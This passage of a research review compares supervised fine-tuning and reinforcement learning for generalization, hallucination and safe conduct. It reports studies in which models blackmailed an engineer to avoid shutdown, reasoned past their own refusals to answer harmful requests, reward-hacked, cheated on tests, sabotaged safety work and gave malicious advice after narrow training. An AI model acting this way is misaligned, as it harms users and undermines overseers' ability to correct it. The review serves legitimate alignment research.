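Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, studied a larger change than a new value for the king. They tested whether SFT on mathematics alone would improve a model's performance in programming and science. They took about 20,000 math problems and had Qwen3-32B write long solutions in which it tried approaches, checked them and backtracked. After discarding solutions with wrong answers, they trained the pretrained model Qwen3-14B-Base on the rest, going through the data eight times.

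At first this made the model much worse. After 20 of the 640 updates, its accuracy on programming problems had fallen from 37.5% to 14.8%, while its average answer had grown from under 800 tokens to more than 14,000. The model was writing longer answers but had not yet learned to use the extra length to solve problems. By the end of training, it solved 55.1% of the programming problems, and its accuracy on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%.

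After only one pass through the data, the model scored just 42.2% on programming, its science score hardly changed, and it became worse at following instructions. Researchers who stopped there would have concluded that SFT on mathematics teaches little besides mathematics. Some earlier studies used training schedules that short.

The choice of demonstrations mattered as much as the training schedule. Training on short human-written solutions to the same problems, many with missing steps, lowered the programming score to 20.4% and the science score to 38.4%. Training on long solutions to Countdown, a number game much like GeneralPoints, raised them to 43.8% and 53.0%. So a model can learn something general from SFT even on a narrow game, if the demonstrations show how to search for an answer.

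The model has to be capable enough to learn this. Qwen3-1.7B, trained on the same math solutions, became worse at both programming and science. On one problem it found the right candidates early, but then copied the form of careful checking without doing any, writing "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it reached the length limit.

Ren and colleagues also trained the 14B model with GRPO, an RL algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With the same questions and number of updates, GRPO reached 44.0% on programming and 51.2% on science, well below SFT. They don't treat this as a general ranking, because the two runs used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to the design of the reward. The SFT model could also copy a stronger model's solutions, while the GRPO model had to find its own.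 Using demonstrations from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Qwen3-32B gave similar results. R1 acquired much of its reasoning through RL, so here too SFT may have been passing on skills that RL had developed.

The same training made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. On a set of 300 such requests, the share it fully complied with rose from 20.0% to 53.7%. When Ren and colleagues removed the long reasoning and kept only the final step-by-step solutions, the share rose only to 23.3%, so the mathematics itself probably did not cause the increase. After the full training, the model often wrote that a request was dangerous, then wrote that its purpose was educational, and answered it. A detector based on set phrases found this kind of reasoning in 67.3% of replies, up from 6.3% before training.

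Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for a way past obstacles and came to treat its own refusals as obstacles. The detector counts phrases, so it can't establish that cause. Their comparison with GRPO covered reasoning and general abilities but not harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether RL on the same problems would have had this effect.

### Staying close to the starting model

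One explanation for RL's advantage is that on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own answers, changes the model less. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and the model gives A 60% of the time, B 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. RL that rewards only correctness can remove the wrong answers and leave A six times as likely as B, which moves the model by a KL divergence of about 0.36 nats. If the demonstrations all happen to give B, SFT trains the model to stop giving A as well, which moves it by about 2.3 nats. Both methods make the model fully accurate on this question, so SFT's larger change adds no accuracy.

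Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove in a simplified setting that RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the fully correct policy closest to its starting point. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. Both methods reached similar scores on the new tasks, but RL left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them much more. The further a model had diverged from its starting point on the new task, the more it had forgotten. This divergence alone accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image task.

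In the image task, a network had to identify handwritten digits as odd or even by answering with a digit, and any even digit was a correct label for an image of an even one. It was therefore possible to calculate which correct labels were closest to what the network already produced. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. Keeping the change in the network's outputs small therefore protected its old skills. RL favours small changes, but SFT can also achieve them with the right data.

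Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own answers and makes bad answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two features separately. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as full RL. Adding wrong answers from another model to an SFT-like method did not help.

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast inside SFT and RL models trained from the same base model on identical data. SFT quickly added many specialized internal features, while RL largely preserved the base model's representations. Disabling a small set of features that the RL model used across many tasks made it generalize significantly worse.

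This account fits the navigation result well, because the starting model could already use relative directions and SFT destroyed that ability. It explains new skills less well. Lin and colleagues added a penalty to SFT for moving the model's parameters away from their starting values. In Sokoban, the strongest penalty raised Llama's score with renamed moves from zero to between 48% and 67%, but lowered its score with the original names from 92% to 77%. In the card game, neither model scored above 10% with any such penalty when face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13. Training on demonstrations that included reasoning brought both models to 86% without a penalty.

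### Learning from examples of the right difficulty

RL may also benefit from ignoring some of its training data. GRPO compares each sampled answer with the average for the same question. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that question. The updates therefore come from questions the model sometimes gets right, whereas SFT trains on every example, including those far beyond the model's ability.

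Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, tested this idea on models that classify images and locate objects in them. They sorted the training examples by whether the model got all, some or none of eight attempts right. SFT on the hardest group raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 7 points but lowered it by 14 points on artistic renderings of the same kinds of object. SFT on the middle group raised accuracy on both.

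The researchers then removed only the hard examples, which made up 13.5% of the data, and ran SFT on the rest. This gave an average accuracy of 62.1% on the OOD tests, compared with 59.5% for GRPO and 57.6% for ordinary SFT. Keeping the easy examples helped, although GRPO learns nothing from them, so SFT did better when it didn't copy RL's selection exactly. Most of these runs updated only a small set of added parameters. When the researchers trained all the parameters of a 3B model, GRPO stayed ahead on the artistic renderings, by 50.6% to 45.0%.

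Difficulty could help explain the original card game result, since the starting model solved few hands and most demonstrations would have been hard for it. But hard examples are not always harmful. Ren and colleagues kept problems that were hard for their model, and it still improved in other subjects. Their demonstrations showed how to reach the answer, while a bare label or formula may leave the model little to learn except the answer. The image experiments offer some support for this. When Lu and colleagues switched to math and science problems with worked solutions from a stronger model, ordinary SFT slightly outscored GRPO, and SFT on the middle group did best.

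### The reward hidden in SFT

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, look for the cause in the SFT objective. RL updates a model in the direction given by the policy gradient, which is the average, over the model's own answers, of the reward times $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The SFT update for a demonstration $y^*$ can take the same form:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) \;=\; \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

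$$=\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\tilde r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right], \qquad \tilde r(x,y)=\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ equals 1 for the exact demonstration and 0 for every other answer. The first line multiplies and divides by the same probability, and the second rewrites the sum as an average. SFT is therefore equivalent to RL with an unusual reward. A correct answer in different words gets a reward of 0, while the demonstration's reward is 1 divided by the probability the model assigns to it. That reward is 2 if the probability is one half, and a million if it is one in a million.

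SFT can train on that answer without the model having to produce it first, so the huge reward does not make its updates erratic in the way it would in real RL. But the reward does make SFT pull the model as strongly towards improbable demonstrations as towards familiar ones. Similarly, Lu and colleagues found that hard examples produced the largest updates.

As a correction, Wu and colleagues propose multiplying the loss on each token by the probability the model currently gives it. A token with a probability of 1% then gets a hundredth of its usual weight. This one-line change outperformed standard SFT on mathematics, programming and tasks with images. The lower weight should also slow learning when a demonstration contains correct tokens to which the model gives a very low probability.

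The derivation is exact, but it does not show that ordinary SFT must generalize badly. Lin and colleagues and Ren and colleagues got strong results with the standard loss by improving the data. Ren and colleagues also point out that Wu's team trained on solutions of uneven quality, like the ones that lowered programming and science scores in Ren's experiment. The correction may help partly by giving less weight to poor demonstrations.

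## Which method teaches good conduct that carries over to new situations

A demonstration shows a model how to act in one situation but usually not why. Several reasons may fit the same examples and lead to different behavior in other situations. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with conversations that express preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things or because they value American things.

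Before SFT, the researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents that explained the cheese preferences. One copy's documents explained them by affordability, and the other's by American culture. Both copies then went through SFT on the same cheese conversations. The first came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The conversations were consistent with either explanation, so the earlier documents determined how each copy generalized.

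Rewarding a model for choosing cream cheese would leave the reason for the choice just as unclear as SFT does, so this argument doesn't favour RL over SFT. A related argument about facts does favour RL.

### Demonstrating facts the model does not know

In 2023 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that SFT can teach a model to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as facts. In an example from his talk, reported by The Decoder, a demonstration pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo". If the model learned this fact in pretraining, the demonstration teaches it to report what it knows. Otherwise, the demonstration teaches it to produce a plausible title. The people who write demonstrations can't avoid the second case because they don't know which facts the model has learned. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model copies the answers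 of a larger one that knows more.

Goldberg's *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) set out the argument in more detail and concluded that truthfulness requires RL. RL scores the model's own answers, and invented answers are usually wrong, so the model should learn to rely on what it knows or abstain. But RL cannot reinforce "I don't know" if the model never writes it. Schulman therefore wanted the model to learn how to express doubt through SFT and when to express it through RL.

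Whether RL teaches a model to admit uncertainty depends on the reward. Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of guessing correctly. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess earns $p$ on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. If a wrong answer also loses a point, a guess earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average, which is better than abstaining only when $p$ is above one half. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most evaluations grade models in the first way and so perpetuate hallucination.

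Some readers of Goldberg's post wanted evidence. One pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, SFT models hallucinated less than RLHF models. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model, and that the difference was small.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the claim about SFT directly in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They trained Google's PaLM 2-S on factual questions and varied the share of answers it didn't already know. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never produced it in many attempts with different prompts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping after five to ten passes through the data avoided most of the harm. When trained only on unknown facts, the model still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had reliably answered before if training stopped early, but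 only 55.8% after 50 passes.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that a model's invented answers tend to resemble the answers to unfamiliar questions in its training data. A possible remedy is to make those training answers "I don't know", so that the model is more likely to write that when it meets another unfamiliar question.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared this remedy with RL. To find questions the model couldn't answer, they sampled 256 answers to each training question and used "I don't know" as the SFT label if all of them were wrong. For RL, they tried two rewards. Both gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, but the first gave −1 for abstaining and the second gave 0. The table shows averages over four sets of factual questions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answering from memory.

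| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| SFT with "I don't know" labels | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| RL, abstaining scores −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| RL, abstaining scores 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Schulman was right about ordinary SFT, which made hallucination much worse. But RL with the cruder reward also made it worse, and eliminated abstention as completely as SFT did. SFT with "I don't know" labels and the better form of RL produced similar amounts of abstention, but RL was better at choosing when to abstain. This difference took another form in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where SFT with those labels gave slightly fewer wrong answers than RL (11.3% against 12.9%) but also far fewer correct ones (9.8% against 18.6%).

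Abstention learned through RL can also carry over to a new subject. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that ordinary RL on mathematics could cut a model's refusals of unanswerable questions by more than 80%. They then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for answering "I don't know" to those. This raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on unanswerable math problems from 2% under ordinary RL to 90%. On unanswerable factual questions, which were not in the training data, the rate rose from 9% to 99%. Accuracy on five sets of ordinary math problems fell by between zero and seven points. A smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model hardly learned to refuse math problems.

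Confident errors are still common. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no expression of doubt.

### Demonstrations that include the reasons

If demonstrations fail because they leave out the reasons for good conduct, adding those reasons should help. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this idea at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The main tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where misconduct would serve its goals. In one, the model works as an email agent and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed the engineer.

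Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mostly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good conduct was RLHF on ordinary chats, without tools or tasks to complete. That had been enough for chatbots, but the good behavior did not carry over reliably to agents.

SFT on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant behaving well in dilemmas similar to those in the tests lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct on three tests only from 22% to 15%. A second set of transcripts was generated with an added instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI and act openly, which was removed before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets, but in the second it more often explained its ethical reasoning. SFT on the second set reduced misconduct to about 3%, and increasing the data to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

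Just 3 million tokens of a quite different kind of data worked equally well. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the AI has no decision to make. The resulting model also did better on a broader test of misconduct than models trained on test-like dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included test-like dilemmas, illustrates their weakness. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

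It is less clear whether the reasons themselves made the difference. To produce the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. Misconduct rose to 19% when the researchers skipped this step, but rewriting could have improved the answers in many ways besides their reasoning.

Another approach is to teach a model the reasons for good conduct before showing it demonstrations. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Li and colleagues similarly trained Qwen2.5-32B on documents explaining principles such as accepting replacement. Following these documents with SFT on ordinary conversations cut misconduct in agent tests from 68% to 5%, while SFT on conversations with written-out reasoning, but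 no documents, cut it to 48%. On Qwen3-32B, SFT with written-out reasoning matched the document method when the researchers used enough data.

In one experiment, these gains survived later RL. Kutasov and colleagues took several versions of a small Claude model, some of which had trained on the constitution documents, and ran RL on tasks designed to reduce harmful behavior. The models that behaved better before RL kept their advantage and continued to improve. The researchers don't claim that a better starting point would prevent reward hacking if the RL tasks encouraged it.

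Kutasov and colleagues mostly used SFT in *Teaching Claude Why* because it allowed faster experiments. They mention that the same prompts had similar effects in RL with suitable rewards, though they give no figures, so the paper is not evidence that SFT teaches conduct better than RL. More varied data helped in RL too. When they added tool descriptions to some of the chats used for RL, the model improved faster on the agent tests, even though the tools weren't useful in those chats.

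### Rewarding good conduct

In June 2026, OpenAI published a larger test of RL, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote rewards for 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model generated conversations that called for these traits in 12 areas, such as health, law and engineering. In one, a user cannot find a study the model cited earlier on turmeric for Crohn's disease. A good answer withdraws the claim and does not invent another source.

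These conversations replaced 5% of the data in an otherwise ordinary RL run. The baseline model had the same amount of RL without them. The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations from outside its training data, with a mean gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

Even when all the added conversations were about health, the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On one test of cheating at impossible programming tasks, where a higher score means less cheating, it scored 0.400, compared with 0.136 for the baseline.

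The gains came from the reward and not from the conversations alone. Rewarding the traits improved the model's results on seven of ten representative evaluations. When the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, the model did not improve significantly on any of the ten.

Part of the change was greater caution, as the new model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with the baseline's 13.2%, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases where neither model refused, the new model scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations. It also did better on 14 of the 16 evaluations based on real user data, though its average gain on those was smaller, at 3.6 points.

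This is good evidence that RL can teach conduct that generalizes, but the main experiments compare one kind of RL with another. They include no model trained with SFT on good answers to the same prompts, so they can't show whether RL or SFT is better.

### SFT and RL on the same safety prompts

Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) made that comparison in *Beyond SFT* for one kind of conduct, declining harmful requests. They used two models that write out their reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B. For SFT, they tried three public datasets of safe reasoning. For RL, they used the prompts from one of these datasets, STAR-1, and scored the answers with an existing reward model. They measured safety with two tests, AttaQ and AIR-Bench, which both run from 0 to 1, with higher scores being safer.

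| Training | DeepSeek 7B, AttaQ | DeepSeek 7B, AIR-Bench | Qwen3-8B, AttaQ | Qwen3-8B, AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

RL came first in every column, but it beat the best SFT dataset by only 0.02 to 0.07. The choice of SFT dataset mattered much more, and fine-tuning on SafeChain made Qwen3-8B less safe than it was before.

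SFT also depended on the match between the data and the model. STAR-1's demonstrations came from DeepSeek-R1, and training on them raised the DeepSeek model's AttaQ score by 0.39 but raised the score of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny Preview by only 0.02. Granite had less room to improve because it started with a higher score, but the DeepSeek model still overtook it. RL avoids this problem because the model learns from its own answers.

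The comparison has limits. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses. AttaQ uses a reward model to score answers, which may favour a method that trains against another reward model. Neither test covers attempts to trick the model into complying, or deception by an agent. Jia and colleagues also tested only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

### How bad conduct spreads under both methods

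Narrow training can also worsen conduct outside the area trained on. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that SFT on insecure code led GPT-4o to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced it at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. After SFT on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme to a user who needed money quickly. SFT on correct advice had no such effect. The claim that an imitator does only what its demonstrators would do offers little reassurance here, since the demonstrations contained nothing about robbing banks.

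Wang and colleagues then trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, using RL with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. It too became more broadly misaligned as training went on. In its written reasoning, it sometimes adopted another character, such as a "bad boy persona". A score contains far less information than a demonstration, so the researchers took the misalignment as a sign that the bad character was already present in the model and easy to bring out.

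The starting model seemed to matter more in RL than in SFT. A version of o3-mini without safety training became much more misaligned under RL than the standard version, whereas safety training made little difference to GPT-4o under SFT. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because RL trains a model on its own answers.

SFT can spread bad conduct in this way only if its data contains bad examples, while RL needs only a reward that bad behavior can earn. Wang and colleagues created such a reward deliberately, but developers can also create one by accident. SFT can still weaken safety without bad examples, as it did when Ren and colleagues' math training increased harmful compliance.

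MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this risk in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). As Jagadeesh and colleagues describe the experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about reward hacks, then used RL to train it on tasks with rewards it could exploit. The model learned to exploit them, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety work. Because the documents had already described reward hacking, the experiment does not show a model discovering the hacks through RL alone. But the misconduct went well beyond the behavior that earned the reward.

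Reward hacking does not always have such broad effects. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on real programming tasks, it increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause general misalignment. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports some emergent misalignment in experiments at the UK AI Security Institute.

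The effect is also far from universal under SFT. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment usually appeared after a model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven runs that showed it, stopping training earlier prevented it while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. Early stopping might help less with reward hacking, because in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment the wider misconduct began around the time the model learned to hack.

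RL on beneficial traits may make a model more resistant to later harmful training. Jagadeesh and colleagues further trained two models on bad medical advice and then gave them a general misalignment test. The score fell by 0.36 for the model that had not been through RL, but by only 0.08 for the model with beneficial-trait RL. The first model had no RL at all, so ordinary RL might provide some of the same protection.

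Another defence is inoculation prompting. Developers explicitly tell the model to misbehave during training, which makes it less likely to misbehave later when nobody asks. The instruction gives the model a different explanation for the behavior that earns the reward, much as Li and colleagues' documents did for the preference for cream cheese. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a version of this method reduced the misalignment that came from reward hacking.
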